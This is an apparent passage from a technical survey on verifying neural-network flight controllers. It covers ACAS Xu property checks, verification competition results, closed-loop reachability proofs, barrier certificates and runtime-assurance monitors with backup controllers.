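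Reluplex was a large advance. In a test on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each, it solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. A commercial optimiser solved three, and none of four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two.

The table shows what it found for the ten ACAS Xu properties. The first four apply to many of the 45 networks, and the others apply to one network each. The last column gives the results of a 2026 competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their individual results are matched to the properties in the order listed.

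| | Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Hours | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 | Holds on 45 |
| 2 | Same region: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 | Holds on 6, fails on 39 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and closing: not "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 | 7.8 | Holds on 42, fails on 3 |
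| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 | 3.5 | Holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Holds | 5.4 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds | 50 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | – | Fails |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails | 11 | Fails |
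| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Holds | 28 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds | 5.5 | Holds |

The failure of property 8 was probably the most useful result for the designers. Reluplex found a specific encounter in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Proof and testing complement each other here because a failed proof gives engineers a concrete test case.

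Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to produce these answers. Several of its creators later built Marabou, a more general successor, and checked the first four properties on all 45 networks. The competition uses the same set, 186 questions in total, and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 correctly: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT from the French research agency CEA, and vibecheck from Stony Brook University. For property 1, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network, not counting start-up. All 45 networks together took little more than a minute, whereas Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41. Some of the gain comes from hardware, because these tools can use graphics processors and Reluplex did not, but most of it must come from better algorithms.

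The two columns conflict only on property 2. Katz and colleagues reported that it fails on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, while the competition tools found that it fails on 34. Several independent tools agree on the newer figure, so the older one is probably wrong. Katz and colleagues had warned that, because of rounding in Reluplex's arithmetic, they could not guarantee that it was sound, i.e. that it would never declare a false statement proved.

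### Larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks are tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each, but the verification competition VNN-COMP also covers much larger ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

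α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 with 3,164 correct answers, or 94%. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024) in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it had no wrong answers in the main track.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

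| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
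| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than size. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but left open more than a third of the questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate less well. The choice of questions also matters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark excludes every case that a simple method could prove.

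The taxiing controller shows how a verifier can avoid the large number of dimensions in a camera image. Its designers attached a second network that generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier then has to cover only those four dimensions. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera can capture others, including images of a scene that an attacker has altered with a sticker.

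The results also show that verifiers need checking. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Some benchmarks are meant to catch such errors, such as one that encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. The transformer benchmark, by contrast, contains almost no false properties. A tool called ACT received full marks on it by declaring all 200 properties proved, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that it may not expose an unsound verifier. For certification, an applicant would want a tool that also outputs a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

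Levy and Perl (2026) object in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the weights. The competition results contradict the first claim in general, though it is fair when the region is wide and the network deep. Needing access to the weights is an obstacle for an outsider assessing a commercial chatbot, but much less of one for an aviation authority, which can make access a condition of approval.

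Their statistical alternative, a tool called RoMA, samples random changes around an input, fits a normal distribution to the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer, and estimates how often a random change would cause an error. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. But Levy and Perl say the method treats failures as random events and does not measure resistance to attack.

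EASA has remarked that formal methods seem to work only locally, around individual inputs. That is about right for camera networks but too pessimistic for ACAS Xu. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed the network accepts, and current tools take under two minutes to determine whether it holds.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error at individual examples. Certified training also takes a small box of inputs around each example, bounds the network's outputs over that box with interval arithmetic or a similar method, and reduces the worst error the bounds allow. The training algorithm can do this because the bounds are smooth enough functions of the weights. In the trained network, even methods that need little computation give fairly tight bounds. Li and colleagues describe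 the same approach for controllers, as well as a loop in which counterexamples from the verifier are added to the training data until the verifier finds no more.

Training a network this way makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind, and the results of running the verifier α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the box alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network reached 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design reached 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Ordinary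 networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. A runway detector with the second network's error rate would miss about two runways in five, which would make it useless even with strong guarantees.

For the smaller changes, a wider network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. Since the unanswered share rose by more than the certified accuracy fell, the wider network may well be just as robust, even though the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. An applicant would still have to choose the narrower network, because a regulator cannot rely on robustness that nobody can prove.

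These figures come from image classification. The trade-off may be milder for a controller with few inputs, because such a network is easier to verify and its designers can keep it small.

### Outside the proof

A proof establishes exactly what the property states, and a person has to choose the property. For example, property 2 for ACAS Xu failed on 35 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behavior was acceptable and the property was too strict, so they did not conclude that the networks were unsafe.

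Katz and colleagues excluded three of the 45 networks when checking properties 3 and 4, and the competition tools found failures on the same three. These networks handle encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. With a minute or more to spare, it may be reasonable to advise nothing yet. But verification cannot show whether an exclusion is sensible or merely convenient, so an authority would have to review each one as carefully as the proofs.

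The regions can also be much smaller than their descriptions suggest. Multiplying out the ranges in property 3, "intruder straight ahead and closing", shows that it covers about one forty-millionth of the input space of each network. Property 4 requires the two headings to be exactly equal, so it covers a slice with no thickness, and an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a radian falls outside it. Ten such properties are useful checks but fall well short of a specification. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table could supply a fuller one, but a network that reads camera images has no such table.

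Newer tools allow richer properties. The format that the competition introduced in 2026 can describe several networks, or several runs of the same one, which global robustness requires. One new benchmark uses it to test, in 50 cases, whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that raising an input never moves an output the wrong way. The property failed in every case. The designers again have to judge whether that matters for safety.

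An attacker can also bypass the proof by falsifying the network's inputs, because a property covers only the numbers the network receives, and these need not match the world. If the attacker makes an intruder at 1,600 feet appear to be at 60,000, the network may advise "clear of conflict", which is correct only for the false distance. A robustness proof helps only if the false reading stays within δ of the true one. The defence against larger errors has to come from the sensors and data links.

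Finally, each of these proofs concerns a single decision. In flight, each advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the distance and angles that the network receives as its next input. For ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. A sequence of individually acceptable advisories could still lead to a collision, for instance by reversing direction too often. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, which requires a model of how both aircraft move.

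## Proofs that cover the whole control loop

A flight may be unsafe even if its ACAS Xu network passes every check on single decisions. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to each advisory and on what the network advises afterwards.

A wrong answer can also be harmless. If the intruder is ten miles away and the network advises a weak left turn where the lookup table would advise nothing, the aircraft turns only 1.5 degrees before the network updates its advisory a second later. A proof about the closed loop, meaning the controller and the vehicle together, can ignore such disagreements because it only has to show that the two aircraft never come too close.

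### Pushing a set of states forward

The usual method is reachability analysis. An engineer describes the possible starting states as a set, such as a range of positions and speeds, and a program works out where the vehicle could be one step later, two steps later, and so on. In the notation of Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, these reachable sets are

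R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π)

where X₀ is the starting set, π is the network, and f moves the vehicle forward one step under the network's command. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, the vehicle is safe for that many steps from every starting state.

At each step, the program bounds the network's output with the kind of bound propagation that verifiers use for single decisions, then applies the vehicle's equations of motion. Exact sets usually take too long to compute, so the program computes larger sets that contain them. This is conservative, but a set that is too large may touch the forbidden region even when the vehicle never would. The error can also grow, because each set is the starting point for the next.

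Suppose a vehicle is x metres off course and a network commands a correction u each second, so that the next error is x + u. If the network computes u = −x/2, the error halves every second, and a vehicle that starts within a metre of its course is within a millimetre of it after ten seconds. But if the verification program bounds the command separately from the position, it computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and that the next error lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its bound grows by half at each step and reaches 58 metres after ten steps.

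Everett and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the relation between position and command. If u is known to lie within 0.05 of −x/2, the program can show that the error shrinks to about 0.1 metres and stays there. For a real network, however, the gap between the lines that bound the command widens as the set gets larger, and a wider gap makes the next set larger. The main remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces, analyse each separately and combine the results.

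### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH competition compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four that attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks: CORA from the Technical University of Munich, CROWN-Reach from the University of Illinois (which builds on α,β-CROWN), immrax from Georgia Tech, and JuliaReach from an international team. The table gives some of the results, but omits immrax because it attempted few of the tasks and modelled the controllers differently.

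| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 12 | 5 s | Holds (33 s) | Holds (58 min) | No answer |
| Simple aeroplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Fails (7 s) | Fails (6 s) | Fails (2 s) |
| Rotating body avoids a set of states | 6 | 3 s | Holds (5 s) | Holds (3 s) | Holds (7 s) |
| Docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No answer | No result listed | No answer |
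| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Holds (412 s) | Holds (135 s) | No answer |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Holds (2 s) | Holds (22 s) | Holds (8 s) |

The quadrotor proof depends heavily on the size of the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only after shrinking the range of each of six variables by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. In the docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Training can also help verification. The designers trained one robot controller on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster.

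These controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. Progress on verifying whole control loops has been much slower than on single decisions. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, though JuliaReach became faster on several.

### Working backwards from a collision

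A program can also start from the forbidden states and compute which earlier states lead to them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example in which a robot's possible paths branch, and the backward method proves safety where the forward method fails. But a network is hard to run in reverse because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so the set of inputs that could have produced a zero is unbounded.

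Bak and Tran found a way to search backwards while running the network only forwards. They set out to prove that the early ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions under assumptions that favour the networks: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The program checks for collisions once a second.

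Their main device is quantisation. Before each decision, they round the state to a grid with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then sees only a finite number of different inputs, and the program can simply run it on each one. Covering every possible collision took 1,267,200 small sets of states. For each set, the search works as follows:

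1. Assume that the aircraft arrived there under a particular advisory. The motion during one second of steady turning is linear, so the program can calculate exactly where both aircraft were a second earlier.
2. Find the grid cells that this earlier set touches, and run the networks on them. Keep only the cells in which a network really does give the assumed advisory.
3. Repeat from those cells. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If the search reaches a cell more than 60,760 feet out, it has found an unsafe encounter for the rounded system.

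Bak and Tran then replay each unsafe encounter without rounding. If no collision occurs, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system.

The first search found collisions in the original system within a minute. Bak and Tran describe four unsafe encounters, the last two from later searches over restricted speeds:

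| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still passed within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into that path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping would probably have avoided the collision |
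| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second encounter is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. An average over simulated encounters can hide such cases, since a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still lowers the total number of collisions.

In the last case, Bak and Tran think a jump in the network's input probably led to the collision. The angle to the intruder runs from −π to π, and both ends mean "directly behind", so the input jumped from one end of its range to the other when the intruder crossed behind the aircraft. This also exposes a weakness in the robustness radius. A tiny error in the measured direction can produce the largest possible change in the input, and a proof that covers small input changes does not cover that.

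Random simulation finds some of these failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, it produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 88,000. But in 150 million such encounters, it found no collisions with the controlled aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. An attacker who can fly an intruder in a straight line at 390 feet per second, about 230 knots, could try to set up the last encounter in the table.

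The collisions are strong evidence against these networks because they happen even under ideal conditions. Bak and Tran report no tests of the original lookup table in the same encounters, so the collisions do not show that compression caused the problem, despite the paper's title. In the first case, the aircraft may have been too slow for any advice given within that range to help.

They did prove that no collision was possible for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speed, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid. Checking all 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. The proof covers only the rounded system, but a manufacturer could choose to fly that system, which would behave like a large lookup table. The method would work for any type of network with few inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another way to combine a table with a network, called a "safety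 net", for ACAS Xu and related systems. The aircraft stores selected entries from the original table, uses them wherever they apply, and consults the network everywhere else.

### Proofs without a time limit

Forward analysis covers a fixed number of steps. To cover a flight of any length, engineers look for a function of the state that acts as a certificate. Let F(x) be the state one step after x under the network's control.

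A Lyapunov function shows that the vehicle settles at a target state, which can be taken as zero. It is a continuous function V with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, V(F(x)) < V(x) for x ≠ 0

for every x in some bounded region V(x) ≤ ρ. Since V always falls, the vehicle can never leave that region, and if F is also continuous it approaches the target.

A barrier function shows that the vehicle avoids unsafe states, whether or not it settles anywhere. It is a function B with

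B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state, B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, B(F(x)) ≥ (1 − λ)B(x) whenever B(x) ≥ 0

for some λ between 0 and 1. If B is not negative now, it will not be negative at the next step, or at any later one. For the vehicle whose error halves every second, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, and B(x) = 1 − x² is a barrier function that keeps the error within one metre.

These conditions involve only one step, so a verifier can check them much as it checks a single decision, with the equations of motion attached to the network. The hard part is finding a suitable barrier function. Engineers can also use barrier functions in flight to correct unsafe commands, but here they are used only for proofs completed beforehand.

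*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids the search by reusing existing proofs. Earlier researchers had proved that a rule for vertical collision avoidance stays safe indefinitely if the encounter starts in a state from which the rule can still work. Teuber and colleagues check whether the network's advisories always obey this rule. If they do, the same guarantee applies to the network.

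Of eight networks that advise climbing or descending, one for each previous advisory, two were safe against intruders in level flight and six were not. In one failure, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The results cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, whereas the ARCH benchmark for a similar system starts from a range only four feet wide. But they exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and even the two safe networks failed in some cases when the intruder was climbing or descending.

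Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. They discovered this only through verification.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

If no suitable rule exists, engineers can train the certificate as a second neural network, alongside the controller. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for controllers that face a disturbance d of limited size. Their certificate V resembles a Lyapunov function and has to satisfy two conditions for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance:

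V(F(x, d)) ≤ ρ

V(F(x, d)) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²

where e is the deviation from the target. The first condition keeps the state inside the region forever. Adding up the second over time limits the total squared deviation to γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus a constant that depends on the starting state.

Training alternates between searching for states and disturbances that violate the conditions and adjusting both networks to remove the violations. Random sampling alone could miss these violations, because they may occupy a tiny fraction of the space. When the search has found nothing for a while, the algorithm tries a larger region. Training doesn't prove that the conditions hold, so α,β-CROWN checks them at the end and finds the largest ρ for which it can prove them.

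The test case was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright, subject to a disturbance of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque. The areas below measure the certified range of angles and angular speeds.

| Method | Certified area | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: quadratic bounds in place of the nonlinear parts | 0.16 | 1 |
| Same controller and certificate, checked with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 51 |
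| Certificate trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 67.5 |
| Certificate and controller trained together | 12.5 | 78 |

Most of the 78-fold gain therefore comes from the better verifier, and training increased the area by a further 52%. The final area is close to the largest possible for that controller and certificate, since the search program found violations once the area exceeded about 13.1. Because γ was 100, the limit on the deviation is loose, and the guarantee that the pendulum stays inside the region is probably more useful.

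The whole procedure took about half an hour, compared with two seconds for the baseline. The controller had only eight nonlinear units and the complete system had only four state variables, so the experiment shows that the method works on a small system but not that it would work for an aircraft.

### Sensor attacks as bounded errors

The pendulum's disturbance acts on the motor, but a proof can treat a false sensor reading in a similar way. Everett and colleagues give the network a measurement y instead of the true state:

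y = Cᵀx + ν, ν_min ≤ ν ≤ ν_max

where C describes what the sensors measure and ν is the error. They introduce ν as random noise, but the reachable set allows for every value in the range at every step. The proof therefore also covers an attacker who chooses the worst error each time, as long as it stays within the range.

In the earlier example, suppose an attacker can shift the measured position by an amount ν of up to 0.2 metres in either direction. The command becomes −(x + ν)/2 and the next error (x − ν)/2. If the error is at most r now, it is at most r/2 + 0.1 at the next step, so it eventually settles to within 0.2 metres, the furthest the attacker can keep the vehicle off course. This bound is more informative than a robustness radius because it expresses the effect of the attack in metres instead of as a change in one command.

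*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the same problem with an older method from control theory. *GUARDIAN* (2026) does the calculation during flight. It computes every true state consistent with the sensor data and a known attack strength, then picks the command that is safest across all of them.

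Attacks on a camera are harder to bound because the attacker changes pixels, while the proof needs a bound on the resulting position error. Someone must first prove how far the altered pixels can shift the network's position estimate, a problem with thousands of inputs.

### Where the guarantees stop

The number of state variables limits these proofs, because halving the range of each of 12 variables already produces 4,096 pieces. Everett and colleagues still applied their method to a system with 270 state variables, so the shape of the equations and the width of the starting set matter too. Time is also a limit, since the ARCH proofs cover seconds and a flight lasts hours. Certificates that remove the time limit have so far worked only for small networks or where someone had already proved a safe rule.

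Every closed-loop proof also depends on a model of the vehicle. The ARCH aeroplane benchmark sets both mass and gravity to 1, and its controller commands forces directly, with no separate model of the air. Even small modelling choices can change the result. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft that starts descending at 22.5 feet per second stays safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command at fixed intervals, but the controller failed in immrax, which assumes continuous updates. Engineers can allow for an inaccurate model by proving the property for a family of vehicles, but the certified region usually shrinks. When Junnarkar and colleagues allowed the motor's effect to vary by 25%, the largest area they could certify was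 8.1.

The assumed limit on the attack is the weakest point in a security argument. An engineer can set a limit for ordinary noise by measuring the sensor and adding a margin, but the limit for an attacker depends on what the attacker can do to the sensor or data link, which no analysis of the controller can establish. If the attacker in the example can shift the measured position by 5 metres instead of 0.2, the vehicle can end up 5 metres off course, even though the proof for 0.2 metres is correct.

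## The case for a monitor and a backup controller

Proofs about a learned controller get harder as the network grows. Advocates of runtime assurance avoid this problem by leaving the network untrusted and fully certifying only the monitor, the backup and the parts that connect them. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly but argues that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety.

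Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a properly designed override guarantees safety whatever the main controller does. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone has poisoned the network's training data, planted a backdoor or changed its weights, as long as the attacker has not also compromised the monitor, the backup or their sensors. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller and describe the override as an addition to it.

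### From Simplex to the F-16

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to 1998, when Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed the Simplex architecture as a safe way to upgrade control software. In 2001 Lui Sha described it in an aerospace context as "using simplicity to control complexity". A simple, well-checked controller protects the system from a more capable one that nobody can check as thoroughly.

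The US Air Force has used an override of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. In this case, the untrusted controller is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows that a late override can work on a fast aircraft, although no one was interfering with the aircraft's sensors.

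ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the approach into a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly meant for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to some functions of crewed ones. Its appendices give worked examples of ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

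### The parts and the switching rule

ASTM divides the system into five parts and requires evidence of sufficient rigour for all of them except the learned controller.

| Part | ASTM's term | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Complex function | Proposes a command |
| Input check | Input manager | Cleans untrusted data and checks it for consistency |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Decides whether the aircraft or the controller is leaving its limits |
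| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on the command from the source the monitor selects |
| Backup | Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state |

The basic switching rule is short. In the notation of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), with u_des for the network's command and u_b for the backup's, the aircraft receives

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_act = u_b otherwise

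Most of the work is in defining the safe set, which may contain only states from which the backup controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no driver could stop it in time, so its state is already unsafe.

Engineers can calculate this set before flight, which leaves little to compute on board but usually produces a set smaller than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight and check that it ends in a state the aircraft can hold, such as a hover for a helicopter or a circle for an aeroplane. This suits complicated vehicles better, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

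Once the backup has taken over, a person or an automatic rule must determine when the network gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the aircraft is in the safe set again. If the network then repeats its mistake, control can switch rapidly between the two controllers, a problem known as chattering. Other systems keep the backup in control until a stated release condition is met.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the backup need the assurance level the learned function would have needed without them, so for a level A function all three must reach level A. This is possible in principle because they can be ordinary software, for which DO-178C was written. The architecture might therefore offer a way around the current limit of level C for learned components, if an authority accepted that the override fully contains the network. The manufacturer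 must also show that a suitable monitor and backup exist at every point where the network will operate, and must forbid operation wherever either is missing.

### A worked example: stopping a descent

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at v = 20 m/s. The backup can accelerate it upwards at a = 5 m/s², but half a second (τ) passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up. The aircraft loses 10 m during the delay and another 40 m while the pull-up stops the descent:

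height needed = vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The monitor must therefore act at 50 m or higher. At twice the sink rate the aircraft needs 180 m, so a fixed minimum altitude would be either unsafe in fast descents or needlessly strict in slow ones. A real system must also allow for terrain and the time needed to level the wings. Still, the rule needs only a few lines of code, and engineers can check it without knowing anything about the network.

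### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

A switch leaves the network alone until the last moment and then ignores it completely. A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It relies on a barrier function B, which must never become negative. Many times a second, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖ over all commands u the aircraft can carry out

subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0

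Here f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state x changes under command u, so the first term of the condition is the rate at which B changes. Because the constant α is positive, B may fall quickly while it is large but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If the network's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the sinking aircraft, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is B = h − v²/(2a), the height that would remain after a full pull-up from height h. Let u be the upward acceleration. The height falls at rate v and the sink rate falls at rate u, so B changes at the rate −v + vu/a, and the condition becomes

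u ≥ a(1 − αB/v)

With α = 0.2 per second and a sink rate of 20 m/s, the filter demands the following:

| Height (m) | B (m) | Smallest permitted pull-up (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 2 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 |

At 100 m, the filter raises the network's command to 2 m/s² if the network commands no pull-up, and leaves a command of 3 m/s² unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how well this works in practice. Hobbs and colleagues count smooth, minimal corrections among the reasons for the growing popularity of runtime assurance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. The optimisation problem may also have no solution if the aircraft's controls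 are too weak or two constraints conflict, and for some vehicles no one can guarantee that the computer will solve it in time. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear vehicle with limited controls is also an open problem.

Jäger and colleagues therefore prefer a Simplex switch with several backups. Before operation, they calculate where each backup can recover the vehicle, and the monitor looks up which backups are usable in the current conditions. They tested the design on a wheeled robot whose main controller was a network trained to imitate another controller. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

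### A flight test in wind

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested barrier filters on a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight indoors against a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans. The planned path passed less than a metre from the centres of two obstacles, and the filter had to keep the quadrotor at least a metre from each centre.

Wind makes the equations of motion inaccurate, which can invalidate the barrier guarantee. One filter that Pan and colleagues tested used flight data to estimate the largest possible disturbance and always allowed for it. Two others adjusted a simple formula for the wind during flight. Their own filter used a small neural network to predict the wind's effect, estimated how wrong the prediction might be, and required the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in that range. The table shows averages over five flights.

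| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the forbidden zone (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter, no wind | 0.00% | 0.13 |
| Cautious filter | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Simple wind formula (two versions) | 53% | 0.06 |
| Network trained in flight, from about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 |
| Network trained in flight, from 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Network trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 |
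| Same network after a further 150 s | 1.38% | 0.12 |

The learned filters let the quadrotor fly closer to the obstacles than the cautious one did, but with more violations. Even 0.38% of a 150-second flight is about half a second inside the forbidden zone. Pan and colleagues had set the range of possible wind effects to contain the true effect only 90% of the time, so some violations were to be expected, but a certified backup would need far stronger evidence. The test conditions were also favourable. Cameras around the room measured the quadrotor's position 120 times a second, so the filter never received a badly wrong position.

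### Checking a certificate during operation

If a barrier function is itself a large neural network, proving in advance that it is valid may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking only the part that matters in the next few seconds.

Their monitor computes every state the vehicle could reach in that time, using the limits on the vehicle's controls but no information about the controller. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier condition along the part of the safe set's edge inside the region, and triggers the backup if the check fails. Because the barrier function is a ReLU network, the monitor can check the condition piece by piece with a few linear inequalities.

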